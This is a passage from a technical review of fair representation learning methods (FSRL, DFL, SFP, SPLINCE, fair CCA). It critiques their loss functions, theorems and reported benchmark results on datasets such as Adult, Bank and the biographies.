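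The proof sets λ = 1 "without loss of generality", but the simulations and tabular experiments use λ = 0.001, and at that value the objective may have no minimum. Multiplying T by a constant c > 0 multiplies both distance covariances by c. Suppose a one-dimensional normal representation is independent of Z and positive exactly when Y = 1. Its squared distance covariance with Y is 0.23, so with α = 0.5 the first term of L is about −0.12c. The normality term grows by less than 0.0005c, so L falls without limit as c increases.

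With λ = 1, the normality term would stop the outputs from growing indefinitely. With λ = 0.001, only the assumed bound on the outputs prevents this, and the architectures that Zhou and colleagues list for these experiments include no such bound. The growth does not directly harm fairness, because it affects both distance covariances equally. But the method is meant to keep the representation near a standard normal distribution, and here it does not.

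### FSRL on health records and biographies

In simulations where Y and Z shared some causes, raising α lowered the error rate and widened the parity gap, as intended. At α = 1, FSRL performed like the unconstrained network. Training the representation on 8,000 observations and the predictor on another 2,000 gave much the same results as using all 10,000 for both.

Zhou and colleagues then tested the method on Adult, with gender as the attribute, and on Heritage Health, which contains records of over 60,000 patients. For Heritage Health, the task is to predict whether a patient's Charlson index, a summary of serious illnesses, is above zero, and the attribute is age in eight groups. They compared FSRL with LAFTR, the adversarial method from the kernel experiments; FCRL, which limits an estimate of mutual information; and Dist-Fair, which uses an autoencoder. In their plots, FSRL was more accurate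 than all three at the same parity gap.

On Adult, T was a linear map and the predictor was a logistic regression, so the complete model was a logistic regression on the original data. Its advantage on this dataset must therefore come from the objective rather than depth.

For the biographies, they applied a deeper network to BERT vectors, with α = 0.5. The gap is again the root mean square difference in true positive rates between women and men.

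| Method | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| No fairness constraint | 81.1% | 16.3 |
| INLP | 74.3% | 7.9 |
| Ensemble of adversaries | 60.2% | 6.1 |
| SUP | 79.3% | 15.7 |
| FSRL | 80.4% | 12.7 |

FSRL loses 0.7 points of accuracy and closes about a fifth of the gap, while INLP loses almost seven points and closes half of it. FSRL's result is modest partly because its penalty targets independence across the whole sample, whereas the gap compares women and men within occupations. Zhou and colleagues leave equalized odds to future work.

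Their evidence that gender is gone from the representation is a set of t-SNE plots, which draw high-dimensional vectors on a plane so that close neighbours stay close. Female and male painters form separate clusters before the treatment and mix afterwards, as do female and male accountants. But even if the groups mix in a two-dimensional plot, some direction in the 768-dimensional representation could still separate them.

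### The DFL block and its loss

DFL attaches a block of new layers to a pre-trained model, such as BERT for text or ResNet-18 for images. The block takes the model's output X and returns a vector T(X) of the same length, so any later layers still fit. It contains three groups of layers, and each layer receives the outputs of all earlier layers in its group. A final layer f predicts the target from T(X).

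Shi and colleagues train the block and the classifier together on a loss with three terms:

E[CE(Y, f(T(X)))] + λ dCov²(Z, T(X)) − μ dCov²(Y, T(X)).

CE is the cross-entropy, which is large when the classifier gives the true class a low probability. The other two terms serve the same purposes as in FSRL, but no term keeps the distribution of T(X) close to normal.

All the experiments use the equalized odds version of the penalty, which is a weighted average of the distance covariances within each target class. The weight of a class is proportional to the number of sets of four people that can be drawn from it in the batch, so it grows roughly with the fourth power of the class size. In a batch of 256 biographies, an occupation with 77 people would get 90 times the weight of one with 26, and an occupation with fewer than four people would get none. The weights don't matter if the distance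 covariance is exactly zero in every class. Otherwise, rare occupations have almost no effect on training, although the true positive rate gap counts every occupation equally.

DFL handles several attributes by joining them into one vector. If the representation has zero distance covariance with that vector, it also contains no information about combinations of the attributes, which pooled marginal slicing can miss.

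### Lowering the penalty without removing anything

As the previous section showed, a network can lower distance covariance by shrinking its output, without removing any information. In DFL, the classifier can enlarge its weights to compensate, so every prediction and the cross-entropy stay the same. If μ = 0, which the method permits, the loss can therefore come arbitrarily close to that of an ordinary classifier with nothing removed.

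The reward for dependence on Y offers only partial protection, because it changes by the same factor. Multiplying T by c > 0 turns the last two terms into

c · [λ dCov²(Z, T(X)) − μ dCov²(Y, T(X))].

Shrinking the network's output lowers the loss when the bracket is positive, but when it is negative, enlarging the output lowers the loss without limit. The population loss therefore has no minimum if some representation makes the bracket negative, and no guarantee can then rest on properties of the minimum. *Deep Fair Learning* also contains no convergence theorem for trained networks.

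Normalizing the representation T(X) would prevent this, but the architecture applies batch normalization just before the last layer, not after it. Batch normalization fixes the mean and variance of each coordinate within a batch. The last layer, which is fully connected and outputs T(X), can then rescale the result freely. Shi and colleagues describe no normalization after this layer and no limit on its weights.

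Moving the normalization to the end would fix the overall scale, but gender could still be recovered from small differences between coordinates. Let S and W be independent standard normal variables, where S is informative about occupation and W about gender. The coordinates S and S + 0.001W both have variance very close to one, and their distance covariance with gender is tiny, but subtracting one from the other recovers W. Whitening T(X) would prevent this, as would a normality term like FSRL's with enough weight.

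### DFL on tables, text and faces

The table gives accuracy and the true positive rate gap for DFL and some of its competitors. In Bank, the target is whether a client will subscribe to a deposit, and the attribute is whether the client is over 25. The last row gives the results after Shi and colleagues froze the representation and trained a new target classifier on it without a fairness constraint.

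| Method | Adult | Bank | BIOS | MOJI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 77.7% / 3.6 | 90.7% / 2.4 | 79.8% / 15.6 | 71.2% / 39.0 |
| Adversarial debiasing | 76.5% / 3.2 | 60.5% / 2.2 | 77.5% / 13.5 | 71.0% / 30.4 |
| INLP | 68.3% / 4.0 | 70.1% / 2.3 | 71.7% / 9.7 | 62.4% / 15.3 |
| RLACE | 72.8% / 3.8 | 72.5% / 2.2 | 77.2% / 13.2 | 72.8% / 15.2 |
| SUP | 70.5% / 3.5 | 70.8% / 2.5 | 76.4% / 12.6 | 69.3% / 10.7 |
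| DFL | 79.2% / 3.4 | 90.6% / 2.3 | 77.9% / 9.0 | 74.6% / 10.5 |
| DFL, new classifier | 79.3% / 3.5 | 90.1% / 2.7 | 77.8% / 9.5 | 74.2% / 10.9 |

DFL's most convincing result is on BIOS, where it lowers the gap from 15.6 to 9.0 and loses less than two points of accuracy. On MOJI, its gap is about the same as SUP's, but its accuracy is five points higher.

Three competitors have smaller gaps in true positive rates than DFL on Adult, and five do on Bank, contrary to Shi and colleagues' claim that DFL achieves the lowest gaps. DFL does have the lowest MCDP, their other measure, on all four datasets. For a two-valued target, MCDP is the largest difference, over all cut-offs, between the shares of the two groups that score below the cut-off. On MOJI, it is 8.4 for DFL, 14.1 for the next best method and 39.9 for the standard network.

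The comparison may also favour DFL. Shi and colleagues chose its α to minimise the two reported gaps on validation data, while keeping at least 95% of the standard network's accuracy. On Bank, every competing method falls far below that threshold, losing 18 to 32 percentage points of accuracy even though the gap was only 2.4 to begin with. Better tuning would presumably have improved the competing methods' results.

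On Adult and MOJI, DFL is more accurate than the standard network, which had no fairness constraint. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025) proves that, if the test and training data follow the same distribution, a fair representation harms performance when it removes information that ordinary training would use. The gain on Adult more likely comes from the standard network having only one hidden layer than from removing the attribute. In MOJI, race is deliberately correlated with sentiment in the training data, so removing race could improve accuracy on test tweets without that correlation.

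The new classifier also provides the best available evidence on whether DFL removed information about gender or only scaled it down. If DFL had only scaled it down, a classifier trained from scratch could have scaled it up again. The BIOS gap rose only from 9.0 to 9.5, which suggests that DFL removed something, although a briefly trained network may miss very small signals. On Bank, the gap rose to 2.7, which is higher than with no treatment, so the claim that these results still beat the other methods does not hold on that dataset.

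On CelebA photographs, DFL greatly reduced the largest gaps. When the target was "attractive", the gap between men and women fell from 40.5 to 2.9, and accuracy fell from 78.3% to 75.5%. Shi and colleagues call this kind of accuracy loss slight. When the network had to remove gender, black hair and pale skin together, the gender gap for the same target was 13.5. The researchers measured the gaps one attribute at a time, so the experiment doesn't show how the method treats combinations such as pale women with black hair.

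### Adversarial training and the missing leakage test

Neither paper reports training a new predictor, linear or nonlinear, to recover Z from T(X). For DFL, such a test should compare people with the same occupation (the target), because equalized odds allows T(X) to carry as much information about gender as occupation does.

A low penalty is a poor substitute for this test. Suppose the representations of women and men are normally distributed with unit variance in every direction, and their means are two units apart along one direction. The best guess of gender is then right 84% of the time. If the representation consists of that one coordinate, its squared distance covariance with gender is 0.24. Adding 767 irrelevant coordinates lowers this to 0.013, because they dominate the distances between people, but the best guess is just as accurate. If the means are only one unit apart in the same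 768 coordinates, the best guess is still right 69% of the time, but the squared distance covariance is about 0.003, which is less than the random error in an estimate from a batch of 128.

In adversarial training, one network produces the representation, a second tests for leakage by trying to predict Z from it, and the first learns to make the second fail. With an unlimited adversary and exact optimisation, this too would make the representation independent of Z. Simai and colleagues note that in practice the removal is often incomplete, training can be unstable, and classifiers trained afterwards may recover the attribute. Zhou and colleagues add that maximising the adversary's error is not the same as removing information. If an adversary is always wrong about a two-valued attribute, reversing its answers reveals the attribute exactly.

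Mogharabin and colleagues object more generally that if removal is defined as the failure of a chosen predictor, the result depends on which predictor is chosen. Distance covariance avoids both that choice and unstable adversarial training, but it depends on how the network arranges points in space. Simai and colleagues similarly criticize rewarding dependence with the Hilbert–Schmidt criterion, because an invertible transformation can change the criterion without changing the information. Such a transformation can also change the reward terms in FSRL and DFL. Simai and colleagues instead reward their autoencoder for accurate reconstruction, and they did use nonlinear classifiers to check for leakage.

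The published comparisons don't show which approach removes more of the attribute. In the FSRL experiments, the adversarial ensemble reached the smallest gap on the biographies but lost 21 points of accuracy. In the DFL experiments, adversarial debiasing lost two points and barely narrowed the gap. This difference probably comes more from the strength of the adversary than from the approach itself.

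Adversarial methods remain in use. *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) trains a model for tables against an adversary, then tests for the attribute with linear probes. With a penalty weight of 25, the probe's AUROC for the attribute fell to 0.542, close to chance, though linear probes can't detect nonlinear leakage. The reported fall in the probe's AUROC for the target, from 0.834 to 0.805, is for a different model, trained with a much lower weight of 0.7.

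### Follow-ups in 2026

Yamada, Konishi and Kawahara (2026), in *Predictive Fair Representation Learning with Variational Autoencoders*, combine a penalty on dependence with a normal prior, a reconstruction loss and a loss that pulls together the representations of people with the same target label. They call the penalty distance covariance, but their formula integrates the squared difference between the joint density of T and Z and the product of their separate densities. This reverses the scaling problem, because spreading the representation out lowers its density. The network can therefore reduce the penalty by enlarging its output, and the normal prior has to limit this. Yamada and colleagues acknowledge that a soft penalty may leave information about the attribute. Their encoder also takes Z as an input, so anyone using it has to know each person's attribute.

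*FairNVT* (2026) splits the representation into a task part and a sensitive part, and adds random noise to the sensitive part. It includes a proof that replacing the sensitive part with pure noise makes the representation independent of the attribute, but the proof assumes that the task part is already independent of the attribute, and achieving that is the main difficulty.

Mogharabin and colleagues retested the linear methods as baselines. On the biographies, SUP lowered the true positive rate gap only from 16.2 to 15.9, a reduction close to the one Zhou and colleagues had found and much smaller than the one in SUP's own paper. LEACE lowered it to 14.5, INLP to 14.9 and *KINDER* to 15.2. Mogharabin and colleagues chose settings by task performance, which favours mild removal, so these figures partly reflect tuning.

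They also found that results depend on whether the classifier is trained together with the removal step, as in DFL. On hospital records, a network trained with the *KINDER* block was 92.0% accurate, compared with 91.9% without it. When they replaced the network's final layers with a linear classifier, accuracy fell to 80.6% and the gap between racial groups rose from 15.4 to 22.5, close to the untreated 23.2.

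## Keeping what the target and the attribute share, late 2025

Most of the methods so far try to remove everything a representation contains about the sensitive attribute, Z. If the target, Y, depends on some of the same directions, this also removes information that a model needs to predict Y. In late 2025, three research groups published linear methods that try to limit this loss. Some loss of accuracy may be unavoidable with any method, and an earlier result gives a lower bound on the errors.

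### The minimum cost of demographic parity

Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, proved a lower bound on error when the target Y and the attribute Z are both binary. If a classifier satisfies demographic parity, its error rates on the two groups sum to at least |p₀ − p₁|, the difference between the groups' base rates.

The proof generalises the first section's argument about surgeons and nurses. If the classifier labels a share q of each group positive, the errors sum to at least

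|q − p₀| + |q − p₁| ≥ |p₀ − p₁|.

In that example the base rates are 80% and 20%, so the sum is at least 60%. If parity holds only approximately, the bound falls by the size of the parity gap, which is the difference between the share of one group that the classifier labels positive and the share of the other.

A similar bound applies to representations. The total variation distance t between two distributions is the largest difference in the probability they give any set of outcomes. If t is the distance between the representations of women and men, any classifier trained on them has error rates for the two groups that sum to at least |p₀ − p₁| − t. With equally large groups, the best possible attacker recovers gender with probability (1 + t)/2, so the bound rises as leakage falls. If that attacker is right 60% of the time, t is 0.2, and the error rates in the surgeon example sum to at least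 40%.

The smallest possible overall error under parity is |p₀ − p₁| times the smaller group's share of the population. In Zhao and Gordon's version of the Adult dataset, 31.0% of the men and 11.3% of the women earn more than $50,000, and women make up 32.7% of the sample. Parity therefore requires an overall error of at least 6.4%. An ordinary network already had an error of 15.7%, so the bound doesn't imply that parity must make this network worse.

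Zhao and Gordon measured the actual loss of accuracy by training the network against an adversary that was trained to recover gender from the network's last hidden layer. The last column of the table is calculated from their bound for approximate parity.

| Weight on the adversary | Overall error | Sum of group errors | Parity gap | Lower bound on the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.7% | 27.5% | 18.9% | 0.8% |
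| 0.1 | 15.9% | 27.8% | 19.0% | 0.7% |
| 1 | 16.2% | 28.6% | 11.3% | 8.4% |
| 5 | 16.6% | 29.5% | 3.2% | 16.5% |
| 50 | 20.1% | 36.0% | 2.8% | 16.9% |

Most of the parity gap disappeared, while accuracy fell by 0.9 points. Raising the weight from 5 to 50 then lowered accuracy by another 3.5 points and hardly narrowed the gap.

In the journal version, Zhao and Gordon (2022) showed that the bound for exact parity is tight. Given the best unconstrained classifier for each group, they constructed a randomized classifier that satisfies parity with the smallest possible error. With more than two groups, the bound has no closed form, but a linear program can compute it. Zhao (2021), in *Costs and Benefits of Fair Regression*, proved a corresponding bound for numerical targets. For example, if a predictor has the same average in both groups but the target's averages differ by 5, the root mean square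 errors of the two groups must sum to at least 5.

These bounds depend on how the target differs between groups, and linear removal can lose much more information about the target than they require. In the previous section's example, where Z is the sign of X₁ and Y is |X₁|, the target has the same distribution in both groups, so parity need not involve losing any information about it. But a method that deletes the sensitive subspace loses all of it.

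### Sequential Fair Projection

In *Understanding Fairness and Prediction Error through Subspace Decomposition and Influence Analysis*, Shi and colleagues propose to delete the sensitive subspace and then return part of it. SUP, their earlier method, estimates only the sensitive subspace. The new one, Sequential Fair Projection (SFP), estimates the target subspace as well and works as follows:

1. Apply a dimension reduction method, such as sliced inverse regression (SIR), to Y and Z separately. This gives two p × p matrices, M_Y and M_Z, whose columns span the target subspace and the sensitive subspace.
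2. Compute M_YΣM_Z, where Σ is the covariance matrix of X, and estimate its rank s with the ladle estimator. This is the number of shared directions.
3. Find the shared directions φ₁, …, φ_s by solving M_YΣM_Zν = λΣν. The solutions with the largest λ come first.
4. Delete the sensitive subspace from X by orthogonal projection, and apply the dimension reduction method again to find which of the remaining directions predict Y. These form the columns of a matrix B̃.
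5. For each m from 0 to s, compute P⁽ᵐ⁾ = B̃B̃ᵀ + φ₁φ₁ᵀ + … + φ_mφ_mᵀ, and represent each person by P⁽ᵐ⁾X.
6. Train a model on each of these representations. Among the models with at least 95% of the unadjusted model's accuracy on validation data, choose the one with the smallest parity gap.

The number m plays the same role as the parameter ε in the kernel method of Tan and colleagues, which moves a model continuously between a fair and a predictive subspace. Because m is a whole number, it has only a few settings to try, and users can see which direction each increase in m adds. In the experiments, Shi and colleagues used a variant of sliced average variance estimation (SAVE) in step 1. They chose m using MCDP, the measure from the DFL experiments, although the published algorithm uses the parity gap.

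The order in which SFP returns directions is questionable. In the simplest case, where the same orthogonal directions matter for both variables, λ is the product of a direction's strength for the target Y and its strength for the attribute Z. A direction with strengths of 0.4 for Y and 0.9 for Z has a product of 0.36, so it comes before one with strengths of 0.8 and 0.1, whose product is 0.08. The second direction is more useful for predicting the target and reveals less about the attribute. Ranking directions by their strength for Y divided by their strength for Z would put it first.

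### Directions that overlap without being shared

Shi and colleagues define the shared directions as the intersection of the target and sensitive subspaces. According to them, returning all s shared directions recovers the whole target subspace, so no predictive information is lost. If the subspaces meet only at the origin, s is zero, and deleting the sensitive subspace should not remove any predictive information.

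Deleting the sensitive subspace can remove information about the target even when the target and sensitive subspaces meet only at the origin. Let X be a two-dimensional standard normal vector, let Y be (X₁ + X₂)/√2 plus noise, and let Z depend only on X₁. The target subspace is then a diagonal line, and the sensitive subspace is the horizontal axis. After X₁ is deleted, the best prediction of Y is X₂/√2, which has variance 1/2. The best prediction from both coordinates has variance 1, so the deletion removes half of the explainable variance.

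More generally, if the two directions meet at an angle θ, deleting one removes a share cos²θ of the variance explained by the other. The loss is a quarter at 60 degrees and 97% at 10 degrees, although the intersection contains only the origin in both cases. For standard normal X, the claim of zero loss holds if the target subspace splits into a part inside the sensitive subspace and a part at right angles to it. Shi and colleagues' Theorem 3.1 assumes this split because it treats the projection of the target subspace as part of the target subspace. In the example, the projection is the vertical axis, which is not part of the diagonal line.

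Some of this loss comes from using linear directions. If Z is the sign of X₁, both X₂ and a person's rank on X₁ within their own group are independent of Z. Using both predicts Y better than using X₂ alone and still satisfies demographic parity.

The algorithm behaves differently from the theory here. The rank of M_YΣM_Z is the number of independent pairs of target and sensitive coordinates that are correlated, whether or not the subspaces intersect. In the example the rank is 1, so the method would identify the diagonal as a shared direction. Adding this direction back restores the full accuracy, but also restores all the information the target's direction carries about Z. In effect, SFP then has only two possible outputs, X₂ and the original data.

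### Correlated coordinates

When the coordinates of X are correlated, two other steps go wrong. Suppose X₁ and X₂ are standard normal with correlation 0.8, and both Y and Z depend only on X₁. The only shared direction is the first axis, but the equation in step 3 gives a direction proportional to (1, −0.8). The corresponding coordinate, X₁ − 0.8X₂, has a correlation of only 0.6 with X₁. In general, if both subspaces are spanned by the same direction b, the equation gives Σ⁻¹b instead of b. Whitening X first would solve this. Shi and colleagues standardised their real data, which sets each variance to one but does not remove the correlations.

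The more serious problem is in step 4. After deleting X₁, the method looks for whatever still predicts Y and finds X₂, which predicts Y only because it is correlated with X₁. If Z is the sign of X₁, the sign of X₂ matches Z 79.5% of the time, even though m = 0 is supposed to be the completely fair setting.

As with SUP, the kept part is guaranteed to be independent of the sensitive coordinates only if X is normal and whitened. SFP may keep a higher concentration of leaked information than SUP, because it selects the remaining directions that predict Y. If Y and Z depend on the same things, those directions are likely to be proxies for Z.

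### The theorems on error and dependence

Theorem 3.2 splits the squared error of the best possible predictor based on P⁽ᵐ⁾X into two parts:

E[Var(E(Y | X) | P⁽ᵐ⁾X)] + σ².

The first part is the variance lost by replacing X with the smaller representation. It cannot rise as m grows, because each representation contains the previous one. The second part, σ², is noise that no function of X can predict. The theorem is correct, but it would hold for any growing sequence of directions, including random ones. It also concerns the best possible predictor, and a model trained on a small sample may do worse with more directions.

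Theorem 3.3 gives a formula for the squared distance covariance between this predictor, f, and a two-valued attribute. Let π be the share of people in group 1, B the average distance between predictions for members of different groups, and W₀ and W₁ the average distances within each group. Shi and colleagues' formula is

2π(1 − π)(B − M),

where M is the average distance between the predictions for any two people. The correct formula is

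2π²(1 − π)²(2B − W₀ − W₁).

The published formula and the correct one agree when the groups are equally large. Otherwise the published formula can be negative, which is impossible for a squared distance covariance. For example, suppose 67.3% of people are men, as in the Adult dataset. If the predictions for men are standard normal and those for women are all zero, the published formula gives −0.028 and the correct one gives 0.045.

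The proof mistakenly uses the overall average difference in Z between two people for everyone. The average difference between a given person and a random other person is actually 1 − π for members of group 1 and π for members of group 0. The error doesn't affect SFP because the algorithm never computes distance covariance.

The theorem also states that the predictor is independent of Z when m = 0, which again requires the missing independence premise. It doesn't establish that the predictor's dependence on Z grows with m. As m increases, the representation never loses information about Z, but the predictor can become less dependent on Z. For example, if X is standard normal and Z depends only on X₁ + X₂, changing the prediction from X₁ to X₁ − X₂ removes its dependence on Z.

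### Asymptotic normality

The remaining theorems concern how much the results vary from sample to sample. Let θ̂ be the parameters of a model trained on n people after the estimated projection, and θ̃ the parameters it would have with unlimited data. By Theorem 5.2, √n(θ̂ − θ̃) approaches a normal distribution with mean zero as n grows. Its covariance matrix is that of

−H⁻¹G + D vec(P*).

G is the gradient of the loss for one person, and H is the matrix of the loss's average second derivatives. The first term is therefore the usual uncertainty from fitting a model. P* is an influence function, which measures how the estimated projection responds to a little extra weight on one person, and vec turns this matrix into a vector. D measures how the parameters respond to the projection, so the second term adds the uncertainty from estimating the directions. Theorem 5.4 extends the result to the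 model's prediction for a given person, which would allow confidence intervals for that prediction.

The result has the standard form for a smooth two-stage estimator, and Shi and colleagues assume the smoothness it requires. But three gaps limit its use:

- P⁽ᵐ⁾X still has p coordinates but usually varies in fewer than p directions. A linear regression then has infinitely many equally good parameter vectors, and H has no inverse. A penalty on the size of the parameters would fix this, as would using only as many coordinates as there are kept directions.
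- The theorem treats m and s as fixed. SFP estimates s and chooses m from the data, and confidence intervals that ignore this choice may be too narrow.
- The formula for P* in the appendix describes only how the estimated shared directions move relative to one another. With a single shared direction its sum has no terms, as if one could estimate that direction without error. The sum should also include the directions outside the shared subspace.

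A corollary bounds the expected squared distance between the parameters of the fair model and those of the unadjusted one. The bound is the squared distance between the two sets of parameters with unlimited data, plus a term that shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the sample size.

### Simulations with and without low-dimensional structure

In the main simulation, X had ten independent standard normal coordinates. Shi and colleagues intended Y and Z to depend on eight directions each, with six in common. They drew all the directions from one set of orthogonal vectors, so the shared directions were orthogonal to the unshared ones and the problem with oblique directions could not arise.

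The simulation doesn't quite produce the intended overlap of six directions between the target and the attribute. The target consists of five numbers, each a weighted sum of the coordinates of X plus noise, so it can depend on at most five directions. With the random weights used here, the intersection normally has three dimensions.

After generating Y and Z, the researchers shifted the data of everyone with Z = 1 by adding half the exponential of their sensitive part, coordinate by coordinate. Because an exponential is always positive, this raises every coordinate. The shift therefore generally has a component outside the sensitive subspace, although the researchers describe it as based only on the sensitive directions. As a result, the directions that were supposed to matter only for the target also differ between the groups.

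The experiment used linear regressions trained on 4,000 observations and tested on 1,000, with 30 repetitions. As SFP returned more directions, the overall error fell and the parameters moved closer to those of the unadjusted model, but the difference in error between the groups and the distance between their distributions grew. This tradeoff is expected. To show that SFP chooses good directions, the experiment would also have needed to compare its order with another, such as a random one.

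In a second simulation, X had 30 coordinates, and the researchers added ‖X‖²/30 to both the target and the score that determines Z. Both then depended on every direction, so no low-dimensional subspace was sufficient. The method estimated 28 shared directions. The unadjusted model had a root mean square error of 3.18 and a difference of 3.06 between groups. As SFP restored directions, the overall error again fell and the difference between groups grew.

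Shi and colleagues conclude that SFP still captures the tradeoff when its assumption fails, but the failure in the simulation is very mild for the target. The added term has a variance of 0.07, compared with about 60 for the linear part of each target variable, so a linear model loses almost nothing by ignoring the term. The simulation therefore tests SFP on a high-dimensional linear problem more than on a nonlinear one.

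### Adult and Bank

Shi and colleagues then tested SFP with logistic regression on Adult and Bank, two of the datasets from the DFL experiments, averaging results over 20 runs. The comparison adds FairMixup, which penalises changes in predictions along blends of the two groups; DRAlign, which aligns the roles of individual neurons across the groups; and DiffMCDP, which penalises MCDP directly. The parity gap here is the difference between the groups' average predicted probabilities, in percentage points.

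| Method | Adult accuracy | Adult parity gap | Adult MCDP | Bank accuracy | Bank parity gap | Bank MCDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 84.9% | 17.4 | 35.1 | 91.2% | 6.7 | 26.3 |
| Adversarial debiasing | 76.5% | 12.5 | 29.3 | 60.6% | 2.0 | 17.6 |
| FairMixup | 74.5% | 3.9 | 24.9 | 59.5% | 1.1 | 13.2 |
| DRAlign | 75.0% | 7.6 | 22.0 | 59.1% | 1.2 | 13.6 |
| DiffMCDP | 73.9% | 5.9 | 11.5 | 60.0% | 1.2 | 11.0 |
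| INLP | 68.3% | 4.2 | 8.6 | 70.1% | 0.9 | 10.4 |
| RLACE | 72.8% | 5.2 | 7.5 | 72.5% | 1.0 | 9.0 |
| SUP | 70.5% | 4.3 | 8.2 | 70.8% | 1.0 | 10.6 |
| SFP | 76.9% | 3.8 | 10.5 | 89.7% | 0.5 | 10.6 |

SFP has the highest accuracy of the fair methods and the smallest parity gap on both datasets, but INLP and RLACE have a lower MCDP on both. The gap in true positive rates, which the table omits, falls from 6.9 to 4.4 points on Adult and from 2.6 to 2.3 on Bank.

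SFP's result on Adult is much weaker than it looks, because its accuracy is only 1.5 points higher than that of a model that predicts a low income for everyone. Zhao and Gordon's figures imply that 75.4% of people in the dataset earn $50,000 or less, so such a model would be right 75.4% of the time and have no parity gap.

A fair representation should do better than a simple lottery, which is a useful benchmark but not a policy to recommend. The lottery applies the unadjusted logistic regression to a random 15% of people and predicts a low income for everyone else. It matches SFP's accuracy of 76.9%. Because a constant prediction adds no difference between groups, every gap shrinks to 15% of its original size. The parity gap becomes 2.6, the gap in true positive rates 1.0 and MCDP 5.3, all lower than SFP's.

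On Adult, SFP also falls nearly four points short of the accuracy its own selection rule requires, which is 80.7%, or 95% of the unadjusted 84.9%. The rule applies to validation data, but a difference this large is unlikely to be chance when accuracy varies by only about half a point between runs. Returning every shared direction should bring accuracy close to the unadjusted level, so at least one setting should have qualified. Shi and colleagues don't explain the discrepancy. Parity doesn't require such a loss either, since Zhao and Gordon's adversarial network reached 83.4% accuracy with a parity gap of 3.2 points, although that gap was measured on final labels instead of predicted probabilities.

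On Bank, SFP meets the rule, which requires 86.6%. About 88% of the clients declined the deposit, so SFP keeps roughly half of logistic regression's advantage over a constant prediction. SFP has a parity gap of 0.5 points, while the matching lottery could only reach about 3. The lottery would again have a smaller gap in true positive rates.

All the other fair methods on Bank are at least 16 points less accurate than a constant prediction. For four of them, this is probably because SFP's table mistakenly lists average precision as accuracy. Average precision summarises how well a model ranks positive cases above negative ones, and it is usually far below accuracy when positive cases are rare. Shi and colleagues ran these four methods with code from Jin, Li and Feng (2024), whose paper *On the Maximal Local Disparity of Fairness-Aware Classifiers* tested them on the same datasets and reported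 average precision. Seven of that paper's eight figures for these methods are within 0.04 points of the accuracies in SFP's table. On Bank, for example, adversarial debiasing has an average precision of 60.54% in that paper and an accuracy of 60.56% in SFP's table.

In Jin and colleagues' experiments, the unadjusted model's average precision on Bank was 61.0%, so the four methods lost 0.5 to 2.8 points, not about 30 as SFP's table suggests. *Deep Fair Learning* gives the same figure for adversarial debiasing on Bank, so much of its apparent lead over that method is probably an artefact too.

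The figures for INLP, RLACE and SUP are harder to explain. A logistic regression can always predict the larger class for every input, so an accuracy of about 70% on Bank suggests that the figure is another measure or that training failed. INLP may also have removed too much. Shi and colleagues ran it for 100 rounds, which can delete 100 directions, and Zhao and Gordon's version of Adult has only 114 columns.

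### SPLINCE and covariance with the target

SPLINCE, the method in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, returns no shared directions. It applies a linear map that makes the covariance between X and Z zero and leaves the covariance between X and Y exactly as it was. If P is the map, then

P Cov(X, Z) = 0 and P Cov(X, Y) = Cov(X, Y).

When Y and Z are binary, P gives the groups defined by Z the same mean and preserves the difference between the means of the target classes. Such a map exists unless some nonzero combination of the target's covariances is also a combination of the attribute's. For example, if Cov(X, Y) were a multiple of Cov(X, Z), P would have to both delete and preserve the same vector.

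In the earlier example with the diagonal target, X is standard normal, Cov(X, Y) points along (1, 1) and Cov(X, Z) along (1, 0). The only linear map that meets both conditions replaces x₁ with a copy of x₂, sending (x₁, x₂) to (x₂, x₂). This preserves the covariance with Y, but the new vector contains only the information in x₂, so half of the explainable variance is still lost.

Preserving covariance is therefore different from preserving the ability to predict. As explained in the section on independence, LEACE and SPLINCE delete the same direction when Z has two values, and linear models retrained on their outputs perform almost identically. The results differ when a model uses the edited vectors without retraining. Suppose the model predicts (x₁ + x₂)/√2, the best prediction for the original vectors. After LEACE it predicts x₂/√2, which halves the covariance between its predictions and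 Y. After SPLINCE it predicts √2x₂, and the covariance is unchanged.

This could help a frozen classifier, because the average scores of surgeons and nurses stay as far apart as before. But it can hurt a model that predicts numbers. In the example, the copied coordinate makes the predictions too variable. Apart from noise, the mean squared error is 0.5 after LEACE and 1 after SPLINCE, and an error of 1 is no better than always predicting the average.

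This amplification grows with the overlap. If the two covariance vectors are at an angle θ after whitening, the map stretches some directions by a factor of 1/sin θ. The factor is 1.4 at 45 degrees, as in the example, and 11 at 5 degrees. When the target and the attribute nearly coincide, SPLINCE preserves the covariance with the target by greatly magnifying the small part of the target's signal that remains after the attribute is removed.

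### Fair canonical correlation analysis

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) takes two sets of measurements on the same people and finds pairs of weighted sums, one from each set, that are as highly correlated as possible. Medical researchers use it, for instance, to find what two kinds of brain scan have in common. An earlier fair version of CCA tried to make the correlations equally strong in each group, but a later classifier can still use the sensitive attribute.

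Hou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Fair CCA for Fair Representation Learning*, wanted weighted sums that are independent of the attribute, but they require only zero covariance because independent sums may not exist. For each set of measurements, their method computes the vector of covariances between the features and a two-valued attribute, restricts the weights to directions orthogonal to it, and then runs ordinary CCA. Covariance-orthogonal removal with SIR keeps the same directions, so the method amounts to removing the difference in group means from each set before looking for what the sets share. It does not use the target at this stage, so it cannot favour directions that predict it.

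Hou and colleagues suggest that any model trained on a fair representation will satisfy demographic parity, equalized odds and group sufficiency. Even full independence between the representation and the sensitive attribute guarantees only demographic parity, and zero covariance guarantees less. Their classifier was a support vector machine with a nonlinear kernel, which can use differences between groups in spread or shape that remain after the means are equal.

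They tested the method on 375 people's MRI scans and scans of tau, a protein linked to Alzheimer's disease. Of these people, 224 were cognitively normal, 121 had mild impairment and 30 had Alzheimer's disease. The sensitive attribute was sex. Each classifier used two weighted sums from one kind of scan, and the researchers averaged the results over five random splits of the data.

Compared with ordinary CCA, the fair version lowered the parity gap from 0.026 to 0.010 on MRI and from 0.028 to 0.008 on tau scans. The AUROC changed little, from 0.782 to 0.773 and from 0.791 to 0.798. But ordinary CCA's parity gaps had standard deviations of 0.032 and 0.024 across splits, so five splits are too few to establish an improvement of this size. The fair version took half a second on these data, compared with 9 and 29 seconds for two versions of the earlier approach.

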